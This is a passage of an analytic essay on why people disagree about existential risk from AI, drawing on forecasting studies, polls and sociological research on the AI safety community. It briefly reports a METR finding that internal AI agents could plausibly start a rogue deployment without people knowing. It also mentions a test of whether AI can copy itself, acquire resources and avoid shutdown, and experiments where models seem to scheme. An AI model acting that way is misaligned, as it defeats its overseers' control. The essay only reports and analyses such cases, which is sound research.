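The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a much tougher test of whether ignorance explains the disagreement. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were safety researchers and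 other researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

For eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic reported spending 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant reported 31.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
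| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
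| Chance of at least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups' estimates barely converged. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of anything the skeptics had said.

By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group did. The skeptics knew about instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and still put the risk near 0.1%. So at least some careful people have long known the case for concern and remain unworried.

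The study also makes several other explanations less likely for these skeptics. They thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most mental work this century, so they weren't capability skeptics in the usual sense. Most were general forecasters, so AI careers and memories of AI winters probably don't explain their calm. Because the concerned participants mostly worked on AI or its dangers, their careers and communities could more easily have influenced them.

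Nor did the skeptics care less about human survival. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The two groups differed mainly in what they expected powerful AI to do. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone is very hard, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. The concerned participants started from the observation that other species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did when humans spread across the continents. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the skeptics wanted evidence of an AI doing something dangerous.

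These differences may partly reflect how Rosenberg and colleagues chose the groups. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, where it helps to assume slow change and distrust elaborate theories. A study that compared worried superforecasters with calm ones could show whether the same differences appear among people with the same training.

The definition of existential catastrophe also matters. It meant extinction, or at least a million years with either a population below a million or a tiny world economy. AI permanently ruling over billions of people wouldn't count, though concerned people fear that too. The skeptics might have been closer to the concerned group if the question had been about losing control of AI.

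The groups came much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, but that question also counted milder disasters, such as half the population dying or people becoming very unhappy with their lives. Counting milder disasters can't be the whole explanation, because the groups still disagreed widely about whether AI would kill most people by 2100. Many skeptics seem to accept that AI may go badly wrong, but not in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

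### The question that was supposed to divide them

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The concerned group's median probability of such a finding was 25%, and the skeptics' was 1%. If it happened, the skeptics would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

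That is a tenfold increase, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The question is open in late 2026, with four years to run. The closest thing to an answer so far comes from METR itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

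This makes the skeptics' 1% look too low. But starting a small rogue deployment inside a company is easier than surviving while people try to shut it down, so the finding doesn't settle whether it is. The two groups might also interpret the crux's wording differently and disagree about which ways of avoiding shutdown should count. Renting servers under several names, for example, is much easier than breaking into a guarded data center.

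Even a clear yes might not have the effect the participants predicted. When asked to suppose that the answer is yes, someone who thinks AI is safe will probably imagine a harmless technicality, while someone who thinks it is dangerous will imagine an AI that defies governments. Kaplan and Newport easily fit the Hugging Face break-in into what they already believed.

Progress in AI alone would not settle the argument between these groups. The concerned participants gave a 10% chance, and the skeptics 20%, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. AI has since solved several famous ones, but both groups had said that such a success would change their estimates of the risk only slightly.

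Neither side's forecasts have been much more accurate than the other's so far. Many participants came from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across 38 questions from that tournament, on AI and other subjects.

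The most informative crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, while the skeptics' median would not change. The skeptics' median would rise to 1% if superforecasters became more worried.

This is some of the best evidence that community matters on both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely reflects trust than conformity, because if people whose judgment you respect change their minds, they have probably learned something. That would be a sensible way to form beliefs, but two groups could still disagree indefinitely if each trusted only its own members.

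### What the public arguments turn on

The adversarial collaboration involved 22 people who had agreed to cooperate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead analyzed what people who may never have met said about AI as guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026.

They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into five types. Definitional premises are about what a word means, factual premises are about how things are now, and forecasts are about how things will be. Causal premises are about what leads to what, and evaluative premises are about what is good or bad.

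Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of these 9,182 pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. For each contradiction, the researchers used the language models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
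|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, though they make up less than two-fifths of the premises. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster.

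In arguments about AI companions, by contrast, speakers who agreed that chatbots make people feel less lonely could still disagree about whether a relationship with one was worth having. There were too few of these arguments for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the method can find conflicts of values where they exist.

The most common pessimistic account of existential risk was that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists replied that nobody has a credible way to build one soon, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve. The second reply is very close to Field's "controllable tool" outlook, so two quite different methods led to the same dividing line.

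The figures depend on how the language models classified the premises. The models classified Yampolskiy's remark about second chances as factual, though it follows from the meaning of "existential" and could just as well be a definition. Many factual premises are also background that nobody would dispute, so it isn't surprising that speakers seldom disagreed about them. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check how the models sorted the disagreements.

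The study by Koçak and colleagues and the adversarial collaboration weaken the idea that one side simply cares more about humanity than the other. But Koçak and colleagues don't claim to know why people hold the views they state. A person's politics or employer could make gradual progress seem more plausible to them, and the disagreement would still look like one about forecasts.

### The certainty trough

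While studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that people's uncertainty about a technology depends on how close they are to it. The people who designed and tested the systems knew their weak points and were fairly uncertain about their accuracy. People who were committed to the missiles but relied on the designers' results had fewer doubts. Opponents of the missiles and supporters of rival weapons had the most. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a plot of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

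On both sides of the AI dispute, people who know the technical work secondhand may be more confident than those who do it. Investors and executives who see impressive results, but not the failures behind them, may be more confident that AI will go well than the engineers who train it. Likewise, donors and campaigners who learned about alignment from researchers' papers may be more confident than those researchers that AI will kill everyone.

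Some well-known people don't fit this pattern. Yudkowsky developed many of the arguments for AI doom himself and is as certain of them as anyone. LeCun helped invent the technology and says he isn't worried at all. A few exceptions don't refute a claim about what is typical, but establishing that claim would take data on many people.

O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", and that researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. However, they report no comparison between people closer to the technology and people further away. They found that researchers worry about many different things, but each researcher could still be confident in their own view.

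Anyone who tests the idea must first decide what counts as close. An engineer who trains language models is close to today's AI, while a safety researcher may know less about training but more about how control might fail. Researchers could ask both, along with investors, campaigners and people who only use AI at work, for their best estimate of the risk and the lowest and highest figures they find reasonable. If MacKenzie's idea holds for AI, the investors and campaigners should give the narrowest ranges, though their best estimates would probably be far apart.

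## Do politics and worldview predict who worries about AI?

Most people with an opinion about AI don't build it, invest in it or study its dangers. Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of them whether it could destroy humanity. According to a theory that predates the dispute about AI, the dangers people fear depend on the kind of society they want to live in. If that is true of AI, politics should predict who worries about it.

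### From sects to scales

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the theory in *Risk and Culture* (1982) to explain why so many Americans had become afraid of pollution and nuclear power. They argued that people face more dangers than they can worry about, so each group picks out the ones that suit its way of life. A voluntary group of equals can't pay people to stay, as a company can, or order them to, as an army can, so it is always at risk of losing members. Such a group keeps members more easily if they believe that big, corrupt institutions outside it are about to cause an irreversible disaster. Douglas and Wildavsky thought this explained much of the environmental movement's alarm, and they compared environmental groups to religious sects.

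In principle, the theory also covered people who weren't alarmed. It held that people who work in markets and bureaucracies worry about some dangers, such as economic collapse or war, and overlook others. But critics objected that the book mostly explained the environmentalists and treated their opponents' calm as close to common sense. Explaining what unites the people who oppose a chemical plant also doesn't settle whether the plant will leak.

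Someone could easily describe small AI safety groups in the same terms, but not Anthropic, which has managers, salaries and shareholders, and whose leaders are also afraid.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, developed a version of the theory, which he called cultural cognition, that lets researchers measure anyone's worldview. He gives each person a score on two scales. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and the other from individualism, the view that people should look after themselves, to communitarianism, the view that society's needs come first. In a short version, people say how strongly they agree with 12 statements, such as that the government should stop telling people how to live. Because everyone gets both scores, researchers have to use the same two scales to explain why some people are alarmed and why others are calm.

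Kahan thinks people accept evidence of a danger more readily when accepting it doesn't threaten their preferred way of life. Hierarchical and individualistic people tend to doubt environmental dangers, since admitting that they are real would justify restrictions on business. But in research on requiring vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, hierarchical people saw more danger in the requirement than egalitarians did. So on this theory, no worldview makes people fearful in general.

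The theory's prediction about AI is unclear. An individualist might dismiss the danger because it invites regulation, or might fear AI as a tool for government surveillance. An egalitarian might fear that AI will make a few companies enormously powerful, or might think that talk of extinction protects those companies. The theory fits all four reactions, so it is of little use without data. Most polls on AI measure party or ideology, which overlap with Kahan's scales but aren't the same thing.

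### When conservatives were the wary ones

Some early evidence comes from *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021), which describes five online survey experiments. In the first, 400 people rated how risky it was to rely on AI. More conservative people saw more risk in AI that diagnoses diseases and in AI that drives cars, but the effects were small. A person one standard deviation more conservative than average (more conservative than about five people in six) rated driverless cars 0.22 standard deviations riskier and medical AI 0.14 standard deviations riskier. On its own, conservatism accounted for about 5% of the variation in risk ratings for driverless cars and about 2% for medical AI.

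In another experiment, Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to judge either an AI that drives a car or one that recommends music. Conservatives saw more risk than liberals did in the driving AI but not in the music AI. Castelo and Ward attribute this to conservatives being more sensitive to threat and uncertainty, and so warier when a mistake could be serious.

If that were the full explanation, conservatives should be especially afraid of extinction, the most serious possible mistake. In Castelo and Ward's first experiment, participants read that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and start to hurt people. They then rated the risk of relying on AI in general, and conservatives' ratings weren't significantly higher than liberals'. Castelo and Ward suspect that people were thinking partly of harmless uses, such as smart thermostats. They also didn't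 study AI with human-like abilities in every area.

### The gap closes, then reverses

National polls at the time also found that conservatives were warier. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, and from 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say yes. By June 2025 the gap had closed (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans had fallen nine percentage points since 2023, to 50%.

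YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares polls from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned about extinction rose by 19 points, while conservatives' answers barely changed.

Democrats were warier than Republicans on several other questions by 2026. They were more likely to call the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows that they also worried more about losing work to AI and were more opposed to data centers in their area. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, found a smaller partisan gap on the danger to humanity, according to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Overall,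 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

| Question | Date | Democrats, liberals or Kamala Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Donald Trump voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| The same | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| Concerned that AI could end humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% | YouGov |
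| The same | September 2026 | 61% | 44% | YouGov |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September 2026 | 70% | 60% | The Express Tribune |
| AI development should pause | September 2026 | 58% | 44% | The Express Tribune |
| Risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Worried about losing work or hours to AI | Early 2026 | 37% | 21% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
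| Opposed to new data centers nearby | Early 2026 | 57% | 38% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The gap between Trump and Harris voters almost disappears among the most frightened people. In the Politico poll, 17% of each group thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). At the other end, 22% of all adults saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

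Republicans have also come to view most AI companies more favorably than Democrats do. In an annual ranking of company reputations by Axios and the polling firm Harris, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. In an April 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one.

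### Temperament or party?

A fixed temperament can't easily explain a gap that closes and reverses within five years. If sensitivity to threat made conservatives wary of AI in 2021, it should have kept them wary as AI became more powerful. But Republicans became less concerned about AI in daily life between 2023 and 2025.

Party cues, which are signals from politicians or commentators about what people like their supporters think, are a better explanation. Trump took office in January 2025 and embraced AI and the companies that build it. The strongest sign of an effect is that Anthropic was an exception in Axios' ranking, with a reputation that differed by only one point between the parties. The company quarreled with the Trump administration in early 2026, when it refused to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans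 had simply come to like AI, they should have warmed to Anthropic as well.

People's trust in regulators also seems to depend on who is in charge. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. A general liking for regulation does not obviously explain why people would answer these two questions so differently.

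Party cues don't explain everything. Democrats' concern about AI in daily life rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. ChatGPT also introduced millions of people to AI during that period, which could have worried them even without party cues. Some people may also have changed parties. If voters who liked technology moved to the Republicans, the party would look less worried even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

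A divide can also appear late because people need to learn what a technology is before their values can affect what they think of it. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about, Kahan and colleagues found no real difference between people with different worldviews until participants received balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits. Learning about AI could have opened a gap in the same way, but for a gap to reverse, what AI means to people must also change, for example from a threat to traditional life into a project of Trump and his allies.

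The parties haven't yet divided completely over AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of adults in an October poll held that view, with concern in both parties. They also report that few people thought either party was better at handling AI. Politicians have disagreed even within the Republican Party. Trump dismissed warnings about AI that September, while some Republican candidates called for caution.

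### Left and right in other countries

If party cues explain the American pattern, left and right may divide differently in other countries. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose repeatedly between two proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

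People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. People on the left and right made much the same choices, even about whether governments or companies should write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected the left to prefer governments. Ideology also didn't predict how strongly people agreed that AI needs regulation.

This doesn't show that politics never matters. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which would miss a divide between people who trust Trump and people who don't. They also combined answers from seven countries for this comparison, so a divide in one country could disappear in the average. And the proposals dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war, and someone can want strict rules in those areas without fearing extinction.

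There is also evidence against them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that political orientation affected whether people wanted legal requirements for AI. However, its statistical model assumed that politics could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse. That assumption is reasonable for most voters, but it means the model can't test which came first.

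Thinking that AI was risky, unpredictable and likely to affect one personally did predict a preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. This helps explain what people want governments to do, but not why some people think AI is risky and others don't.

### Gender, age, trust and knowledge

Women are somewhat warier of AI than men in most of these surveys. In Castelo and Ward's first experiment, women rated its risks between seven and 11 points higher on a 100-point scale. Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?* asked 403 American adults in October 2025 about 16 worries, from misinformation to superintelligence, and tested which personal characteristics predicted their average level of concern. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only noticeable predictors. Politics, age, education, income and religiosity didn't predict concern, and all the characteristics together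 explained just 8% of the variation.

The result for spirituality gives little support to the claim that AI doom is a religion, because the effect was very small and the measure averaged worries about scams and job losses with worries about superintelligence. Travis M. also found that people who worried about one of the 16 risks tended to worry about the others, so at least in this sample, people who feared superintelligence weren't ignoring present harms. More conservative people were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination caused by AI, but about equally worried about superintelligence.

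Age has no consistent effect. Lundgren and Tallberg found that older people were more likely to want regulation. But in a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely to want slower development than those 65 and over. This may be because the young have more to lose at work. According to Axios, 42% of the youngest adults expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, who are mostly established in their careers.

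Distrust of AI companies could make people more worried, if they doubt that executives will keep the technology safe, or less worried, if they doubt the executives' warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the Politico poll, about half thought that leaders who warn of extinction mean it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation.

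Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the public's fear either. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, from MarketingProfs, describes a late 2024 poll in which 36% of all adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In a YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI were concerned about it ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used it. Travis M. found no link between knowledge and concern. All three relied on what people said about themselves, and people who claim to know a lot don't always. Lundgren and Tallberg used a short factual quiz, and people who did well on it were more likely to want regulation. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

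The preference for safety over innovation also varied by country in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in India and China may care more about the growth AI could bring.

### What people mean when they say they are worried

Small changes in wording can matter more than politics. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% came three years later, but Quinnipiac also asked about a weaker claim, that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival. When it asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI acting on its own.

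Many people who expect a catastrophe don't treat it as urgent. In a June 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Hashim and colleagues report that AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns even in September. Perhaps these voters feel helpless, or fail to grasp what extinction would mean. But some may be expressing a general dislike of AI when they say it will kill everyone. Party cues could easily affect an answer like that without affecting what people would say if they had to bet on it.

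### The same number explains both sides

Liberals are now 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI ending humanity. A conservative could cite this gap as evidence that liberal politics makes people afraid of AI, and a liberal could cite it as evidence that conservative politics makes people ignore the danger. The gap alone doesn't show which group has the normal amount of fear.

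Only liberals' answers changed after 2023, but conservatives' answers may also need explaining, because AI changed enormously in those years. If the new evidence should have alarmed people, we need to explain why conservatives didn't become more worried, and if it shouldn't have, why liberals did.

Even when a correlation is real, we can infer little from it about any one person. If we pick a Harris voter and a Trump voter at random from the Politico poll, there is a 54% chance that they agree about whether AI poses at least a moderate risk to humanity, a 28% chance that only the Harris voter thinks it does, and an 18% chance that only the Trump voter does. Anyone who dismissed the Harris voter's fear as partisan would have to explain why most Trump voters share it.

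Castelo and Ward's wording shows how easily researchers can treat only one side's view as needing an explanation. Their title says that conservatism predicts aversion to AI, though the same data would support a title about liberalism and overconfidence. They thought AI could save lives in medicine and on the roads, so they tried to make conservatives more favorable to it. They wrote two articles in favor of medical AI. One appealed to purity, which conservatives tend to value, by stressing that AI would reduce the number of infected people, and the other appealed to fairness. Conservatives responded about equally to both. A second attempt, which added appeals to tradition and patriotism, also failed. Castelo and Ward didn't try to make liberals more cautious, but liberals who read the purity article supported medical AI less than those who read the fairness article.

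## Which camp have scholars studied more?

Researchers who study the AI dispute seem to have tried more often to explain the beliefs of the worried side. Castelo and Ward, for example, set out to explain why conservatives were wary of AI. Information scientists have examined people who fear AI as a community with its own forums, training programs and donors. Scholars discuss people who don't fear AI mainly to refute their arguments.

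Belonging to a community can cause a belief even if nobody in it is corrupt or irrational. The community influences which books newcomers read and whose judgment they trust, and it makes some opinions embarrassing to voice. A university department or a company can do this as easily as an online forum, so an even-handed researcher would look for this influence in all three.

### Inside the AI safety community

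The fullest study of this kind is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. It appeared in the journal First Monday, which also published Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. Ahmed had previously studied China's social credit system, according to Princeton CITP, the university center where she and her co-authors worked. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge.

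The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who cares about ethics. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds online forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. She decides to spend her career reducing the danger from AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Then she realizes that the community that influenced these decisions is also shaping how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

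Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions, all of which leave public records. The paper's main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthen each other. For example, a forum post might persuade a reader, and a career adviser might then help that reader find a job in AI safety. Forecasts that powerful AI is near make the job feel urgent. The new researcher's papers then appear on the forums and persuade other readers. Prizes draw ambitious newcomers toward problems the community already considers important.

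Money speeds this up. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave grants to many of the community's organizations and researchers, but it closed within a year when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving afterward, so it didn't depend on that one donor, though it had others. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

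Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the community more notable. The article reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join the AI Alignment Forum. People must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area also live with, date or socialize with one another. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

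Transformer also quotes a group of scientists who think this closeness affects research. They worry that people who already fear AI will read too much into experiments in which a model seems to scheme against its users. They think researchers who taught sign language to apes in the 1970s made a similar mistake because they badly wanted the apes to talk. This charge is more specific than the claim that a community reinforces its own beliefs, and outsiders can check it by repeating the experiments.

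The study by Ahmed and colleagues is harder to check. Its student is imaginary, and public posts are better evidence of what members believe than of what persuaded them. Established sciences also have much the same arrangements, so a community can look much the same whether the beliefs it passes on are true or mistaken. Medical students, for example, read the textbooks their teachers recommend, take career advice from doctors and compete for prizes, and they come to believe, correctly, that germs cause disease.

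Ahmed and colleagues say they won't examine parallel communities in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who often oppose the AI safety community. That is a reasonable limit for one paper, but without a comparison we can't tell whether the AI safety community shapes its members' beliefs more than other communities do.

### Who belongs to it

Effective altruists also study themselves. The think tank Rethink Priorities received 2,078 responses to its 2024 survey of the movement.

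| Characteristic | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Men | 68.8% |
| Women | 26.3% |
| White | 75% |
| Left-leaning | 70% |
| Right-leaning | 4.5% |
| Vegan or vegetarian | 45.8% |
| Attended a university ranked in the top 25 | About 30% of those who named a university |
| Median age | 31 |

Critics often point out that the movement is mostly white, male and highly educated, but these traits don't obviously explain its concern about AI. In surveys of the public, women are somewhat warier of AI than men, so a mostly male movement should, if anything, be less worried than average. Many engineers who build AI without fearing it are also young men from leading universities. Politics doesn't obviously explain the concern either, because the movement leaned left and worried about AI when Republicans were still warier than Democrats of AI in daily life.

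The survey isn't a census of people who fear AI, either. Nobody knows who all the effective altruists are, and less committed ones are probably less likely to answer. Many effective altruists care more about malaria or farm animals than about AI, and plenty of people who fear AI have nothing to do with the movement. Its members also don't all share the philosophy that critics attribute to them. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) describes a 2024 survey of about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. According to Berg, the effective altruists seemed lukewarm about longtermism, particularly about making it the movement's main focus.

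Some survey evidence does fit the idea that community shapes belief. In an earlier edition of the effective altruism survey, Moss and Schmiess found that people more involved in the movement gave more support to longtermist causes, which include reducing the risk from AI. In one edition, personal contact with other members was among the most common answers to a question about what had helped people's involvement. Members may become more concerned about the far future as they spend time with people who care about it. Or those who never agreed may lose interest and leave, so that those who remain were concerned all along.

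Interviewers have tried to separate members' own views from their friends'. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field how an AI catastrophe might happen, told them to avoid deferring to others' opinions, and asked what big mistakes their own community had made. These are good questions, but someone who learned an argument from a friend years ago may now sincerely consider it their own.

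### Skepticism as a mistake to correct

The closest equivalents on the other side are two surveys of skepticism by people who think the danger is real. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, wrote the first alone in 2021. He sorts skeptics partly by why he thinks they are mistaken: they lack technical training, are experts in the wrong branch of AI, haven't read the literature, or know only weak versions of its arguments. He also includes members of skeptics' organizations, who question everything by profession, and people whose careers depend on AI. He calls skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings" who are making a great mistake.

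Yampolskiy mainly suggests education as a remedy, since he thinks an intelligent person would find it hard to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. The skeptics in the forecasting study by Rosenberg and colleagues later studied such work and remained unconvinced. Other suggestions, several of them from Seth Baum, include warning people about misinformation in advance and damaging the reputations of those who spread it. Yampolskiy also passes on advice to avoid very vivid disaster stories when introducing the subject to the public.

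In the second, longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Their headings include "Crux of Time Illusion", for people who say superintelligence is too far off to worry about, and "Using History to Predict the Unpredictable Future". They respond both to denial, which dismisses the danger altogether, and to a more measured skepticism that accepts some risk but questions how large it is.

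The headings imply that skeptics are mistaken before the argument starts. A forecaster who expects the future to resemble the past may be wrong about AI, but the same habit works well for many other subjects. If superintelligence is centuries away, someone who thinks so isn't suffering from an illusion.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are also inconsistent about motives. They say early on that their survey will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Later, they write that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda, and invite readers to consider motives on both sides. But they quote a writer's explanation for why Peter Bentley, one of the computer scientists Kruel interviewed, is calm, which is that he is "simply offended" by criticism of a field he has worked hard in.

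Like the work on the AI safety community, these surveys try to explain people the writers disagree with, or at least distrust. But Ahmed and colleagues describe institutions and habits that could persuade a sensible person, while the two surveys of skepticism mostly describe individual errors and interests. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy worked from published arguments, so their survey can't show how teachers and colleagues influenced the skeptics. Field, who used a questionnaire, came closer to studying skeptics as people, but he too drew a lesson about how to communicate AI safety to them more effectively.

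### Has anyone studied the unworried as a community?

To study skeptics as Ahmed and colleagues studied people worried about AI, an ethnographer would spend months in a company or university department, listening to what people there say about extinction and watching how a new employee learns which worries sound serious and which sound silly. No such study of industry optimists or a mainstream AI laboratory seems to be well known, though one might exist under a title that doesn't mention risk.

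Scholars have studied people who build AI. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years among the makers of expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s, but she studied what they counted as knowledge, not whether they feared their machines. It would also be useful to know why many of the roboticists Geraci met at Carnegie Mellon had never discussed Moravec's predictions. They may have considered the predictions and found them weak, or nobody around them may have thought the subject respectable.

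Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought of alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion of people who raised AI risk to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A student who noticed this suspicion would have had a reason to keep quiet about AI risk, or not to read about it. This is the same kind of social influence that critics find on LessWrong, but the evidence for it among academics is a couple of remarks to a journalist.

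Critical scholars have described their own community. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) is an autoethnography, meaning that the researchers studied themselves. The three graduate students, who felt like outsiders in computer science, recorded 16 hours of their conversations over six months, looked for common themes and wrote three accounts of their experiences.

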